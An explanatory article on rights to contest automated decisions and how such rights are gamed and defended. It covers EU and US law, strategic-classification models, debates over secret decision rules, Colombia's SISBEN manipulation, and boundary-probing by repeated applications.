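# Contestability and gaming: how rights to challenge automated decisions are exploited and defended

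## What a right to challenge an automated decision opens up

Contestability is the ability of a person affected by a decision to challenge it and have it reconsidered. The term is used mainly about automated decisions, in which software turns facts about a case into an outcome. For example, a bank's scoring system refuses a loan, a benefits agency's program stops a payment, or a platform's classifier takes down a post. People have long been able to appeal decisions by officials and judges, and laws and AI ethics codes have extended the idea to decisions made by machines.

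People can also exploit this right. A refused applicant can learn from the reasons what went wrong, but later applicants can use them to work out what to put on the form. Appeals that let reviewers correct mistakes also give people with weak cases another try. Anyone who designs a right to challenge has to decide how much of this abuse to tolerate and how much of the right to give up to prevent it.

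### The parts of contestability

To work, a challenge needs notice of the decision, reasons for it, a chance to answer, a review, and a remedy if the review finds a mistake. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example that shows how most of these fit together. A bank lends only to people in continuous employment, and its rule counts any career break as an interruption. It refuses an applicant. She can do nothing until she hears of the refusal (notice). She then learns that her career breaks were the cause (reasons) and replies with evidence that her employer encouraged them so that she could train (a chance to answer). Someone with the power to change the outcome looks at that evidence (review). If she is right, the bank grants the loan and may also rewrite its rule to exempt training and parental leave (remedy).

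She could challenge the refusal itself, the steps that led from her breaks to the refusal, or the rule as it applies to everybody. Leofante and colleagues point out that she can object to the refusal without any explanation, but has to be shown the reasoning or the rule before she can challenge it. The bank therefore has to disclose more as her challenge moves from the refusal to the reasoning to the rule.

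The case for this right rests partly on dignity and autonomy, because people should have some say in decisions that shape their lives. It also rests on accuracy, since software often works from faulty or incomplete data and the person affected may be the only one who knows it. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) examines what companies, universities, public bodies and individuals told the Australian government about a proposed AI ethics framework that listed contestability as a core principle. Of the 116 published submissions, 65 discussed contestability. These submitters disagreed about what it is, but they agreed that its purpose is to protect individuals and expected it to need the same processes as a challenge to a human decision.

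In practice, parts of the appeal process are often missing. Lyons and colleagues cite reports by the AI Now Institute, a research body in New York, on US states that used algorithms to make decisions without telling people a decision existed, explaining it adequately, or saying how to appeal. They also cite a survey of 519 social media users by the researcher Sarah Myers West. Some platforms had no review process, and many of the 230 users who did appeal had difficulty, often because nobody told them how to start or because they got no answer. Any worry about abuse has to be weighed against the fact that many honest people cannot get a hearing.

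### The law in outline

Article 22(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects and rest on the person's consent or on a contract. The person has the right to obtain human intervention, state a view and contest the decision. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, as published on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" when an organisation relies on certain high-risk AI systems for a decision that seriously affects them. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to send a statement of reasons to users whose content or accounts they restrict, and requires all but the smallest online platforms to run a free complaint system whose rulings cannot be purely automated. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity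 Act requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant an adverse-action notice that states the specific main reasons or explains how to request them.

Article 86 of the AI Act, which gives a right to an explanation, applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, kept that date but postponed other parts of the Act until 2 December 2027 for the systems Article 86 covers. These systems are listed in Annex III and include those used in employment, education and access to essential services. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the postponed parts include the rules that classify a system as high-risk. The right to an explanation is therefore formally in force before the rule that identifies which systems it covers, and the amended Act does not say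 whether a refused applicant can rely on it in the meantime. The GDPR may change too. In August 2026, the lawyer Kowalski (2026) reported in *AI Act* that a draft regulation amending it was still before the European Parliament.

These laws provide different parts of contestability. Article 86 and the American notice provide reasons but do not oblige the decision maker to look at the case again. The GDPR provides a review, but Lyons and colleagues note that official guidance leaves the organisation to work out how to conduct it. Only the Digital Services Act sets out both reasons and a complaint procedure in any detail. These differences affect abuse as well as protection, because each part of the process exposes something different.

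### Learning, manipulating, flooding

The reasons given for a decision expose the decision rule, meaning the criteria, weights and thresholds that turn the facts of a case into an outcome. Someone who collects the reasons for many refusals, or who applies repeatedly with slightly different figures, can work out where the thresholds lie. Learning the rule this way is a form of abuse, and filing applications or appeals to do it is called probing.

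A person who has the chance to answer can manipulate the outcome by shaping the file, or the story told to the reviewer, to win regardless of the merits of the case. This can happen before the first decision or on appeal.

The duty to review challenges lets people overload the reviewers. If challenges take much less effort to write than to review, a modest number of people can flood an office with more work than it can handle. Flooding needs no bad intent, since a wave of justified complaints after a bad software update strains the office just as much. AI tools that draft complaints in seconds widen the gap in effort. The abuses also reinforce one another, because manipulation is easy once somebody has learned the rule, and an overloaded reviewer is less likely to notice it.

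Very different people file challenges. An honest claimant believes the decision is wrong, usually files once, and knows little about how the system works. An opportunist suspects the decision was right but files anyway because it takes almost no time or money. Paid representatives act for both. They see hundreds of cases, so they learn which arguments win without deliberately testing the system, and much of their work is ordinary and useful. Organised attackers want something larger than one favourable decision, such as a supply of approved accounts to sell or the removal of a rival's posts.

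AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on somebody's behalf, can act for anyone on this list. They add no motive of their own, but they change the price and speed of each attempt. Leofante and colleagues surveyed the literature on contestable AI in 2024 and found work on individuals, representatives, group actions, experts and regulators as challengers, but no approach built around an AI system in that role. They argued that a contestable system should be ready for challenges from AI systems.

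A reviewer often cannot tell from a single appeal which of these people sent it. Most defences therefore apply to the appeal procedure itself, and so affect everyone who uses it.

### Proxies and gaming

Manipulation is possible because decision makers rarely observe what they care about. A bank wants to know whether an applicant will repay, and an employer wants to know how a candidate will perform, but neither can know this when making the decision. They rely instead on proxies, measurable features that stand in for the quality of interest. Cofone and Strandburg, in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, describe proxies as more or less tightly tied to that quality. Past performance in a very similar job is a tight proxy for future performance, while length of experience or an interviewer's sense of a candidate's energy is a looser one. In general, the looser the tie, the easier it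 is to change the proxy without changing the quality.

Gaming means changing a proxy to get a better decision without changing the quality it stands for. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard illustration. The number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school, so a school could in theory use it to select pupils. Parents who know this is the criterion can fill the attic with books that nobody reads. The count then goes up without the child being any better prepared, so it no longer predicts school performance.

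Gaming needs to be distinguished from both fraud and improvement. Hardt and colleagues confine gaming to methods that are neither dishonest nor against the rules, which separates it from fraud, though a reviewer will meet plenty of cases in between. If the parents read the books with their child and the child learns from them, that is improvement, because the quality has changed along with the proxy. Cofone and Strandburg go further and call gaming socially undesirable only when it makes the proxy less informative about what the decision maker wants to measure. On their account, a deserving person who adjusts her file to get around a flaw in the rule does no harm, because she corrects an error that the system would otherwise have made.

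This makes it hard to sort information into safe and dangerous kinds. Lyons and colleagues discuss recourse, in which a refused person receives a list of changes that would reverse the decision. An honest applicant can use the list to improve her finances or spot an error in her data, but a gamer can use it to choose which details to manipulate.

### The basic model

Strategic classification is the mathematical study of decision rules when people change their features in response to them. Hardt and colleagues model it as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds knowing it. "Jury" first publishes a rule f, which accepts or refuses each possible set of features. "Contestant" has features x and may change them to x′ before the decision, at a cost of c(x, x′). Contestant picks the x′ that maximizes f(x′) − c(x, x′), and so changes features only when the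 gain from acceptance exceeds the cost. Jury wants to classify the original x correctly but sees only x′.

A small example makes this concrete. A lender scores each applicant by

s = 3a + 4b,

where a is months in the current job and b is savings in thousands, and it lends to everyone who scores 50 or more. Suppose that 50 is the right place for the line as long as the figures are genuine, so that people at or above it repay and people below it default. Suppose also that a loan is worth a move of up to 3 units of distance to every applicant. One unit is a month of apparent job tenure or a thousand of apparent savings, and a mixture of the two counts by straight-line distance.

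Applicants gain the most points per unit of change by moving both figures in proportion to their weights. One unit in that direction adds √(3² + 4²) = 5 points, so an applicant whose true score is s needs (50 − s)/5 units to reach 50. Three units add 15 points, so everyone with a true score of at least 35 can reach 50 without improving their true score.

An applicant with 5 months in the job and 5 thousand saved scores 15 + 20 = 35. She counts a trial period as part of the job, which brings a to 6.8, and borrows 2.4 thousand from a relative for the week when the bank inspects her account, which brings b to 7.4. Her score rises by 15 points to 20.4 + 29.6 = 50, but she is no more likely to repay than before. If she had put all 3 units into savings, she would have gained only 12 points, and 3 extra months of tenure would have gained her 9.

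At exactly 35 the cost of moving equals the gain, and models differ on what a person does then. In the model of Hardt and colleagues she stays where she is, but in a later version, from *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018), she moves. The lender example follows the later version. The example's weighted sum and straight-line cost are still common in current work, such as *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026).

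The lender can respond by raising the bar by 15 points, the most that gaming can add to a score. With the bar at 65, a person whose true score is below 50 needs more than 3 units to reach it, which is more than the loan is worth to her. Everyone with a true score of 50 or above can still reach it, so the lender accepts the same people it would have accepted if nobody had gamed. Hikri and Rosenfeld state as a known general result that strategic responses can lower the accuracy of any given rule but do not change the best accuracy a decision maker can reach.

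The decision-maker can also put less weight on features that are easy to change, as Milli and colleagues suggest for a social network that ranks pages by their number of likes. It can try to keep the rule secret too, though the value of secrecy is disputed. Hardt and colleagues looked for the best rule that would still work once published. They found an efficient way to compute a nearly optimal one when each state has its own price and a move costs the difference, as it does with books. For cost functions in general, even a good approximation is computationally intractable unless P = NP, which would overturn a central assumption of computer science. They also tested the method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Even with a cost function that was only roughly right, it beat a standard classifier once spammers gamed slightly. But the model generated the spammers' responses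 in that test, and real people seldom optimise so precisely.

### Who pays for the higher bar

An honest applicant with 10 months in the job and 5 thousand saved has a true score of exactly 50, which got her a loan under the old bar. To get the loan she deserves under the new bar, she must dress up her figures to gain 15 points. Gaining them costs her 3 units, the full value of the loan to her. If she has scruples about that, or does not know that others do it, the lender refuses her. Something similar already happens in American lending. Milli and colleagues note that even creditworthy people routinely open credit lines they do not need in order to improve their scores.

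Milli and colleagues call this cost the social burden of a rule. For each person, they take the smallest cost of reaching any set of features that the rule accepts. They then average over the people who deserve acceptance:

social burden of f = E[ min c(x, x′) over all x′ with f(x′) = accept | the person is deserving ].

The average includes only people who deserve acceptance. The table shows the calculation of the measure for four deserving applicants with true scores of 50, 55, 60 and 70.

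| Acceptance bar | Lowest true score that can get in | Cost to the applicants at 50, 55, 60 and 70 | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 45 | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 0.75 |
| 65 | 50 | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1.5 |
| 70 | 55 | 4, 3, 2, 0 | 2.25 |

With the bar at 70, the applicant at 50 would have to spend 4 units to get a loan worth 3 to her, so she gives up and the lender loses a good customer. The measure still includes her 4 units because it is based on the amount a deserving person would have to spend to be accepted, whether or not she spends it.

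Milli and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for a broad class of cost functions, those in which looking like a better prospect always costs more and looking like a worse one costs nothing. As the bar rises from the point that would be best if nobody gamed, the institution's accuracy improves up to a peak and then declines, while the social burden never falls. Any gain in accuracy over the naive rule therefore comes with a heavier burden on deserving people. In the lender's case, the range worth considering runs from 50 to 65. Milli and colleagues argue that the right choice usually lies between the ends of such a range and depends on what is at stake for each side, whereas earlier research had mostly recommended one end or the other. A lender that loses little on a bad loan, for example, has a weak case for 65.

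The burden also falls unevenly. Suppose a second group of applicants has the same true scores but pays twice as much to raise them by the same amount, because they have no relative to borrow from. At a bar of 60 their social burden is 1.5, against 0.75 for the first group, and at 65 it is 3 against 1.5, so the gap doubles as the lender becomes more accurate. The applicant at 50 in this group now faces a cost of 6 for a loan worth 3, so the lender's defence against gaming has shut her out. Milli and colleagues prove, under two definitions of disadvantage, that such a gap widens as accuracy improves, and illustrate it with data on FICO scores, the credit scores American lenders commonly use.

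An appeal could spare her the cost. She could show the lender her real figures, 10 months and 5 thousand, and ask it to judge her on those, since 50 was the right cutoff all along. But the applicant who inflated her 35 to 50 can make the same appeal with papers that look the same. Whether the lender can afford to hear both appeals depends on how well its reviewers can tell a genuine 50 from an inflated one, and on how much checking costs.

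## Whether keeping decision rules secret reduces gaming

Raising the threshold for approval to counter gaming makes it harder for deserving applicants to qualify. Secrecy is meant to avoid this, since people cannot tailor their behavior to a rule they do not know. Agencies and companies widely rely on secrecy, but its theoretical support is much weaker than its wide use suggests, and in one well-documented case a hidden formula stopped working once local officials obtained it.

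### Who asks for secrecy and why

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, uses a scoring program called DIF to choose which tax returns to audit. Cofone and Strandburg (2019) describe how the agency hides both the formula and the results, so taxpayers cannot find out even their own scores. Judges have accepted this secrecy. In a 2012 California case, the concern was that people who learned their scores could lower them and escape an audit. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argues that if the IRS concentrates on people who meet certain criteria and those criteria become public, everyone else learns that cheating is fairly safe.

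Exemption 7(E) of the US Freedom of Information Act similarly lets agencies withhold guidelines for law enforcement investigations if releasing them could help people get around the law. The FBI has made the same argument about devices that track mobile phones. One of its unit chiefs stated in an affidavit that discussing them in court would let suspects develop countermeasures.

Companies reason similarly. Credit bureaus warn that borrowers who knew the scoring formula would hide risky behaviour. Card issuers hide their fraud checks and often change them, because a thief who knew the transaction size that triggers an alarm would stay below it. When the campaign group Consumers Union sought several American insurers' scoring models, the insurers kept them confidential by arguing that the models were trade secrets and that secrecy served the public.

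The argument for secrecy is strongest when applied to audits and fraud checks. The people they target want to escape notice, and the checks are sparse enough to avoid, as when a driver who knows the location of a police checkpoint takes another road. Cofone and Strandburg note that such avoidance rarely helps job or loan applicants, because they want the institution to assess them.

### What has to be true before disclosure does harm

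Cofone and Strandburg accept that some disclosures help people game decision rules, but they think decision makers exaggerate how many do. They argue that a disclosure seriously increases the risk of gaming only if four conditions all hold. The proxy used in the decision must be loosely tied to the quality that ought to decide the case. The disclosure must concern features that people can change. The benefit of a better decision must outweigh the burden of changing those features in whatever combination the rule requires. And the changes must improve the proxy without making the person any more deserving.

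Many features cannot be changed, so disclosing that a rule uses them can help people contest the rule without helping them game it. Suppose an employer prefers tall candidates for a job stocking shelves. A short candidate who learns this cannot grow, but she can object that short workers are better at stocking the lower shelves.

Even when people know a rule and could evade it, doing so may not be worthwhile. If the police treat a last-minute plane ticket bought with cash as a sign of drug smuggling, a smuggler could book two weeks ahead with a credit card. But smugglers presumably pay cash at the last minute for good reasons, such as leaving no records, and giving that up may hurt their business more than the occasional search.

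The conditions also help identify which parts of a system are safe to publish. Cofone and Strandburg use the example of a program that helps to decide parole by predicting whether a prisoner will be arrested again. The parole board's real concern is violent crime, and rearrest is only a stand-in for it. Prisoners cannot change the choice to predict rearrest, so publishing it gives them nothing to exploit and lets everyone debate whether it is fair. The sources of the data are usually safe to publish too, because prisoners rarely help record it. The risk comes mostly from publishing the features that people can alter and the way the program combines them.

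Cofone and Strandburg therefore suggest publishing the list of features and withholding the weights, as banks and credit bureaus already do. They argue that gaming will be difficult for people who know only the list, even when the rule is a simple weighted sum. But this may depend on how easy the weights are to guess. The lender in the previous section gave 3 points for each month in the job and 4 for each thousand saved, and an applicant could make 3 units of change. If she knows the weights, she gains 15 points. If she knows only the two features and splits her effort equally between them, she still gains 3 × 7/√2, or about 14.85.

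An equal split would do much worse with hundreds of features, some of which count against the applicant in certain combinations. Cofone and Strandburg rely on this when they argue that complex machine-learning models are harder to game than they look, since a person would have to understand the combination and then coordinate many changes. Their view was reasonable in 2019 for a person working by hand, but it is less reassuring where software can recover a hidden rule by repeated queries.

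The people who warn about gaming also have their own interests. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) treats the decision maker as an agent of the public who may hide a rule because it is biased or badly made. The temptation is stronger with loose proxies, which are the easiest to game and the most embarrassing to reveal. For example, a software company that screens applicants by the computer magazines they subscribe to has a real gaming problem. It could keep the criterion secret or switch to grades in software engineering courses, which applicants can hardly improve without learning some software engineering. Secrecy is cheaper for the company, but it leaves the bad rule in place.

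New York City's school admissions lottery shows how broadly officials invoke the threat of gaming. An algorithm matches pupils to schools using priority rules and random numbers. Officials have defended its secrecy partly by saying that parents would game it, though parents cannot alter a random number. To meet the conditions, the city would have to specify what information parents could exploit, which parents could exploit it, and how.

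Cofone and Strandburg propose a test for when more disclosure is warranted that needs no access to the rule. Decision makers would publish how often their systems err, in which direction, and for which groups, since knowing the error rates doesn't help anyone game the system. Large gaps between groups, or errors mostly in one direction, would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the decision maker could rebut. This would not settle every case, because institutions often never learn about their mistakes. A lender, for example, sees which borrowers default but not which refused applicants would have repaid.

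### Responses worth encouraging

Disclosing decision rules can also prompt real improvement, as when a borrower who hears that lenders look at late payments starts paying on time. Keeping the rules secret prevents this improvement as well as the gaming.

Cofone and Strandburg defend people who correct a system's errors even when they do so through outright deception, which is more contentious. Suppose the parole program counts drug addiction because addicts are often rearrested for minor offences. A prisoner who would never hurt anyone hides her addiction, and the program recommends release. She has misled the program about her risk of rearrest, but a well-designed rule would have reached the same decision. Job applicants who change their names on a form to avoid racial bias do something similar, though their case is more sympathetic.

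The legal scholar van den Boom argues in *The right to game AI-systems* that when a high-stakes system is opaque and official channels fail, people have a right to experiment with it or subvert it as a legitimate way to contest it. The proposal is a deliberate provocation rather than a draft law. The right would apply where a decision is high-stakes, the system scores or classifies people, the public has an interest in fairness or in preventing harm, and a claim of trade secrecy hides inequality rather than protecting innovation.

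The worked example is an imaginary dashboard for drivers whose insurer monitors them through a device in the car. It breaks the risk score down into 35% hard braking, 25% driving between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., 20% speeding, 15% high-risk areas and 5% total mileage. A simulator shows the driver that halving her hard braking would cut her premium by 15%. But a driver who brakes less sharply is probably driving more safely, so the dashboard mostly encourages improvement, and an ordinary right to disclosure would cover it.

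The proposal is harder to defend where people do deceive the system. Van den Boom concedes this for insurance claims, where customers who know the amount above which the insurer investigates can keep their claims just below it. Other customers then face higher premiums or stricter checks. A person may be justified in getting around an error that affects her, but the institution cannot allow this only for people who are right about the error, whereas an appeal lets someone check whether they are right.

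### When applicants have to guess

Secrecy would work best for the lender if applicants knew too little about the rule to change anything in response. The lender could then keep its cutoff at 50, the correct level, without burdening deserving people. In practice, people act on guesses about the rule, and the lender does not know what they guess.

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, give this problem a measure:

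price of opacity = error rate of the hidden rule − error rate of the published rule,

where both rules are designed to withstand gaming. They derive a condition under which the price is certain to be positive. The decision maker then does better by publishing, even if it cares about nothing except its own accuracy.

The lender's four deserving applicants have true scores of 50, 55, 60 and 70. Suppose four undeserving ones, with scores of 20, 30, 40 and 45, also apply. A published bar of 65 sorts all eight correctly, as before. If the lender hides the bar and a rumour puts it at 55, the applicant at 50 raises her figures just enough to reach 55, and those at 55 and 60 do nothing because they think they are safe. The bar is still 65, so the lender wrongly refuses all three. That is three mistakes in eight decisions, so the price of opacity is 37.5 percentage points. A rumour of 80 would lead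 to the same three mistakes, because those applicants would give up, and the applicant at 70 would spend 2 units unnecessarily.

Learning what the rumour was would help the lender only a little. If the rumour puts the bar at 55, applicants whose true scores are 40, 45, 50 and 55 all present a score of exactly 55. Two of them deserve a loan and two do not, so any bar the lender sets produces at least two mistakes.

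Disclosure often benefits the firm but not necessarily its users, according to work by Wang and colleagues (2023) as summarized in *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026). *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* also simulates ride-hailing drivers with language models and finds that the effect of telling drivers the rule depends on how the platform assigns rides.

### Hiding a rule that keeps changing

Institutions also revise their rules as they learn from mistakes. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study a decision maker that does this while hiding the current version. Applicants know only the earlier versions, much as students know past admission cutoffs. They respond to a weighted average in which the latest known rule counts 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on, with γ between 0 and 1. Over a long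 history the weights add up to

1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = 1/(1 − γ).

The sum is roughly the number of past rounds that influence applicants, which is 10 when γ = 0.9. If the lender replaces its rule, the new rule makes up only 10% of what applicants respond to after one round, and it takes seven rounds to pass half. Until then, the lender can keep making mistakes it has already tried to correct. This is the intuition behind the main result of Shao and colleagues, in which hiding the rule can multiply the bound on the number of mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), or tenfold in this example.

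Secrecy can also raise the bound in another way, even when memories are short. If a rule is public, people who cannot reach acceptance have no reason to change their figures, so the lender sees the real ones and can learn from them. If the rule is hidden, these people may change their figures anyway, and many different applicants can end up with the same file, so the lender cannot tell what any of them started from. The second multiplier is the largest number of starting points that can lead to one file, which Shao and colleagues write as k_in. They prove that each multiplier is unavoidable in some circumstances, and they give a method whose bound grows by both together, apart from minor terms.

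These are worst-case results for a decision maker that does not randomise, and they assume that some fixed rule would classify everyone correctly once people had responded to it. In the model, a decision maker that already knew that rule and never changed it would make no mistakes, whether or not it published the rule. The harm arises when a decision maker keeps its rule secret while it is still learning. Real institutions usually still have something to learn, and a rule that never changes gives outsiders the most time to work it out.

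### Publishing several possible rules

A decision maker can also disclose its rule partially. Hikri and Rosenfeld analyse a case in which the decision maker names a set of possible rules and commits to using one of them, without saying how likely each is. Their example is a firm that announces a coding interview on either problem-solving or the fundamentals of algorithms. A candidate who is good at only one has to study the other or risk failing.

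They assume that people prepare for the worst case. If Γ is the published set, a person with features x chooses the x′ that maximises

(the smallest value of f(x′) over all rules f in Γ) − c(x, x′).

The first term is favourable only if every rule in the set accepts x′. People therefore change their features only when satisfying all the rules at once is worth the effort, and they then choose the change that takes the least effort.

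In the lender's case, this can protect the original bar of 50. Suppose the lender plans to use 3a + 4b ≥ 50, where a is months in the job and b is savings in thousands, but announces that it may instead use 4a + 3b ≥ 55. An applicant with 5 months and 5 thousand would need 3 units to reach the real bar. But she scores only 35 under the alternative and would need at least 4 units to reach 55. The loan is worth 3 to her, so she does not change her figures, and the lender refuses her on her true score. The honest applicant with 10 months and 5 thousand passes both tests without changing her figures.

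Two possible rules do not stop everyone. An applicant with 12 months and 2 thousand has a true score of 44 and can satisfy both rules for 1.2 units. A third possible rule requiring savings of 6 thousand would stop him, since he would need 4 units. But the honest applicant would fall short of that rule too, so to be safe she would borrow a thousand that she otherwise would not need. Adding possible rules can never reduce the number of units deserving people need to be certain of acceptance.

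Hikri and Rosenfeld tested the idea on artificial data with simulated users. A naive rule, trained as if nobody would game it, classified 62.9% of cases correctly once users responded. A fully published rule designed to withstand gaming reached 88.4%. Accuracy rose to 94.5% with two possible rules and 99.2% with three, at a lower social burden than the fully published rule. Part of that gain reflects how the data were built. Several straight lines separated the deserving from the undeserving, so no single weighted sum could classify everyone correctly, but a set of three could imitate the true boundary through its effect on behaviour.

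A second experiment used real census records from Alabama, again with simulated behaviour, and let the decision maker announce a range for each weight. Accuracy rose as the permitted ranges widened, then levelled off because the method stopped using the extra room. When a rule designed for full disclosure was made vague afterwards, its accuracy soon fell to 50%, which is no better than chance on data split evenly between the two outcomes. An institution therefore cannot expect to benefit just by announcing its existing formula vaguely. The benefit also depends on an outside limit on vagueness, since a decision maker without one could announce both a rule and its exact opposite, which would tell people nothing.

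The assumption that applicants plan for the worst case matters a great deal here. Suppose an applicant has 5 months and 6 thousand, and her true score is 39. The loan is worth 3 units to her. She can reach the real bar for 2.2 units but would need 3.4 to satisfy the alternative, so if she is cautious she does nothing. If she is willing to take a risk and thinks there is an 80% chance that the lender will use the real rule, the attempt is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 units. That is more than the 2.2 she needs, so she goes ahead and gets the loan. Hikri and Rosenfeld say that their approach suits people who will work for a guarantee rather than rely on luck, and all their simulated users behave this way. Opportunists will take more chances. A representative with hundreds of clients can accept some losses, and cheap AI agents make a failed attempt cost less. If the lender always picks the same rule from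 the set, applicants can also soon work out which one it is from its decisions.

### Colombia's poverty score

In the 1990s Colombia introduced a poverty score called SISBEN to decide who could receive subsidised health insurance and, later, other benefits. Municipal staff interviewed households about their housing, utilities, education and family members. Software from the central government turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. In towns and cities, families scoring 47 or less qualified for the insurance. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) examined about 18 million individual records collected in urban areas between 1994 and 2003.

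Municipal officials did not know the formula at first. They learned it some time after July 1997, and a sharp break then appeared in the distribution of scores. Many families scored 47 or just below, and far fewer scored just above. Camacho and Conover compared these scores with ones calculated from separate household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had a reason to adjust the answers. The survey scores ran smoothly through 47, so economic change does not explain the break. Better targeting by officials does not explain it either, because they kept interviewing in poorer and richer neighbourhoods in much the same proportions.

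The records also show some of the ways people cheated. Camacho and Conover looked for municipalities where unusually many families had given almost identical answers in the same month. Of these families, 97% scored below 47, and 91% were interviewed after 1997. The first figure partly reflects the interviewers' focus on poorer neighbourhoods, where many honest scores also fell below 47. In most records the stored score matched the answers, so cheaters had generally changed the answers rather than the score itself. A few municipalities, however, recorded clusters of zeros that the answers could not have produced.

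Politics appears to have driven much of the manipulation. The break at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were close and a few extra votes mattered more. It was smaller in places with more community organisations and more newspaper readers, though Camacho and Conover treat this as suggestive. Some households cheated without help from officials, and there were stories of families hiding belongings or borrowing children for the interview. But the formula went to municipal officials, who were best placed to use it because they ran the interviews and processed the data.

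Secrecy protected the score itself for about three years before 1997, but it did not stop politicians from exploiting what they knew. Many residents believed that having an interview was enough to qualify, so many local politicians arranged more interviews around elections. Once residents learned that the score determined eligibility, and officials learned how to produce the right score, the manipulation shifted to the interview answers.

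### Experiments in Kenya and Indonesia

The Colombian case shows that a leaked formula can do damage, but not how much accuracy an institution loses by publishing a formula on purpose. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight measured that loss in a field experiment in Kenya, reported in the July 2023 version of *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2018). They built a smartphone app that recorded how participants used their phones and paid them according to what it inferred. The experiment imitates the digital lenders common in Kenya, which turn phone records into credit scores.

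They first measured how hard each behaviour is to fake by having the app offer randomly chosen participants money for particular behaviours, such as making more calls in a week or receiving more texts. Outgoing communications were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, and texts were easier than calls. Complicated measures, such as how much the length of a person's calls varies, changed less than simple averages. People also differed widely, and those who described themselves as tech-savvy found manipulation easier.

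Björkegren and colleagues then built these costs into the rule. In their basic model, a person's score is a weighted sum of behaviours, and the cost of changing a behaviour grows with the square of the change. If each extra text earns β and sending d extra texts costs (k/2)d², the person sends β/k extra texts, because beyond that point another text costs more than it earns. A standard method picks the weights that best fit people's behaviour before any reward was offered. The robust method picks the weights that will fit best after everyone has made this adjustment, even though they fit the original data somewhat less well.

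In the final stage, participants received offers such as up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app guessed from their phone use that they had a high income. Some learned more than others about how the app would decide. Disclosure lowered performance by 17% on average for standard rules and by 6% for robust rules. Björkegren and colleagues also estimated that moving from secret to public rules would lower performance by less than 8% if the decision maker used the best available rule under each.

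That last figure is the most useful for policy, because an institution that has to publish its rule would presumably redesign it first. For a lender on thin margins, 8% may still be a lot. The experiment's stakes were small, about the size of a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time, and larger stakes would justify more effort to game the rules. But the secret rules had little time to leak, so the comparison probably overstates the benefit of secrecy.

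Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Banerjee, Hanna and others as an example of gaming by survey respondents. In randomly chosen Indonesian provinces, the government added questions about flat-screen televisions and mobile phones to the census it used to target aid, which covered 25 million households. Six months later, households in those provinces reported fewer televisions in a separate survey, but the difference then faded. Television sales did not change, so learning what the government looked at had temporarily changed people's answers but not their purchases.

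Secrecy would not have prevented this, because households could tell from the question that televisions might count. Cofone and Strandburg make the same point about any information an institution requests from the person it is judging. Checking the answers, or taking them from records the household does not control, deals with the problem more directly.

### Whom secrecy keeps out, and for how long

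Secrecy works best against people who face a decision once, have no adviser, and see only their own result. It works much less well against people who can compare cases. A tax preparer with a thousand clients gradually learns which returns draw audits without seeing the DIF formula. In a study that Cofone and Strandburg cite, Uber drivers pooled what they knew in online communities and exploited weaknesses in the company's system. Secrecy offers no protection against insiders who have the formula, and Colombia's experience suggests that outside scrutiny does more to restrain them.

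How long a secret lasts depends largely on how many decisions people can observe. An exam paper stays secret because candidates see it only when it is too late to prepare. A lender that decides thousands of applications a week by the same rule reveals a little about that rule with each decision. It can protect itself by changing the rule often, just as Uber kept closing the loopholes its drivers found. Björkegren and colleagues call this mixture of obscurity and periodic retraining the "industry approach". They object that an institution using it discovers manipulation only through decisions that have already gone wrong, which may be tolerable when little is at stake but is dangerous in finance or government.

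Faster updating does not necessarily help either. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models lenders who set low, medium or high bars and borrowers who can improve, fake their figures or do neither. Both groups gradually copy whatever has been working. Lenders tend to drift towards high bars, which burden good borrowers, and quicker retraining can lead to a state in which gaming by unqualified borrowers prevails. Better detection of faked figures eases the problem, and so does telling refused borrowers how to genuinely improve. The model is abstract, and its outcomes depend on the payoffs chosen.

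On this evidence, the IRS has a better case than most for keeping its score secret. Taxpayers file once a year and learn little from the result, the agency wants them unsure whether it will check, and an audit gives them a chance to show that their figures are right. A benefits agency has a much weaker case. Its staff know the formula, advisers see hundreds of claims, and a claimant who has been wrongly refused needs to know the rule to find the mistake. Such an agency would usually do better to publish a rule built to withstand gaming and focus on verifying claimants' answers. If it keeps anything secret, the best candidates are the exact weights on features that people can easily change, and only until the current round of applications closes.

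## Learning the decision boundary from repeated applications and appeals

Someone who probes a system is looking for its decision boundary, the line between the cases it accepts and those it refuses. Reconstructing the whole rule from the system's answers, exactly or approximately, is called model extraction. This can take thousands of attempts or just one, depending on how much each answer reveals.

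### Searching with yes-or-no answers

Suppose a lender accepts everyone with 3a + 4b ≥ 50, where a is months in the current job and b is savings in thousands. A prober guesses that the rule is a weighted sum but doesn't know the weights or the threshold. He keeps a at 6 and varies the savings. The lender refuses him at 5 thousand and accepts him at 10 thousand, so the boundary lies between them. He then repeatedly tries the midpoint of the remaining gap: 7.5 (refused), 8.75 (accepted), 8.125 (accepted), 7.81 (refused), 7.97 (refused) and 8.05 (accepted). After six halvings, he has located the true boundary of 8 thousand to within 0.1 thousand.

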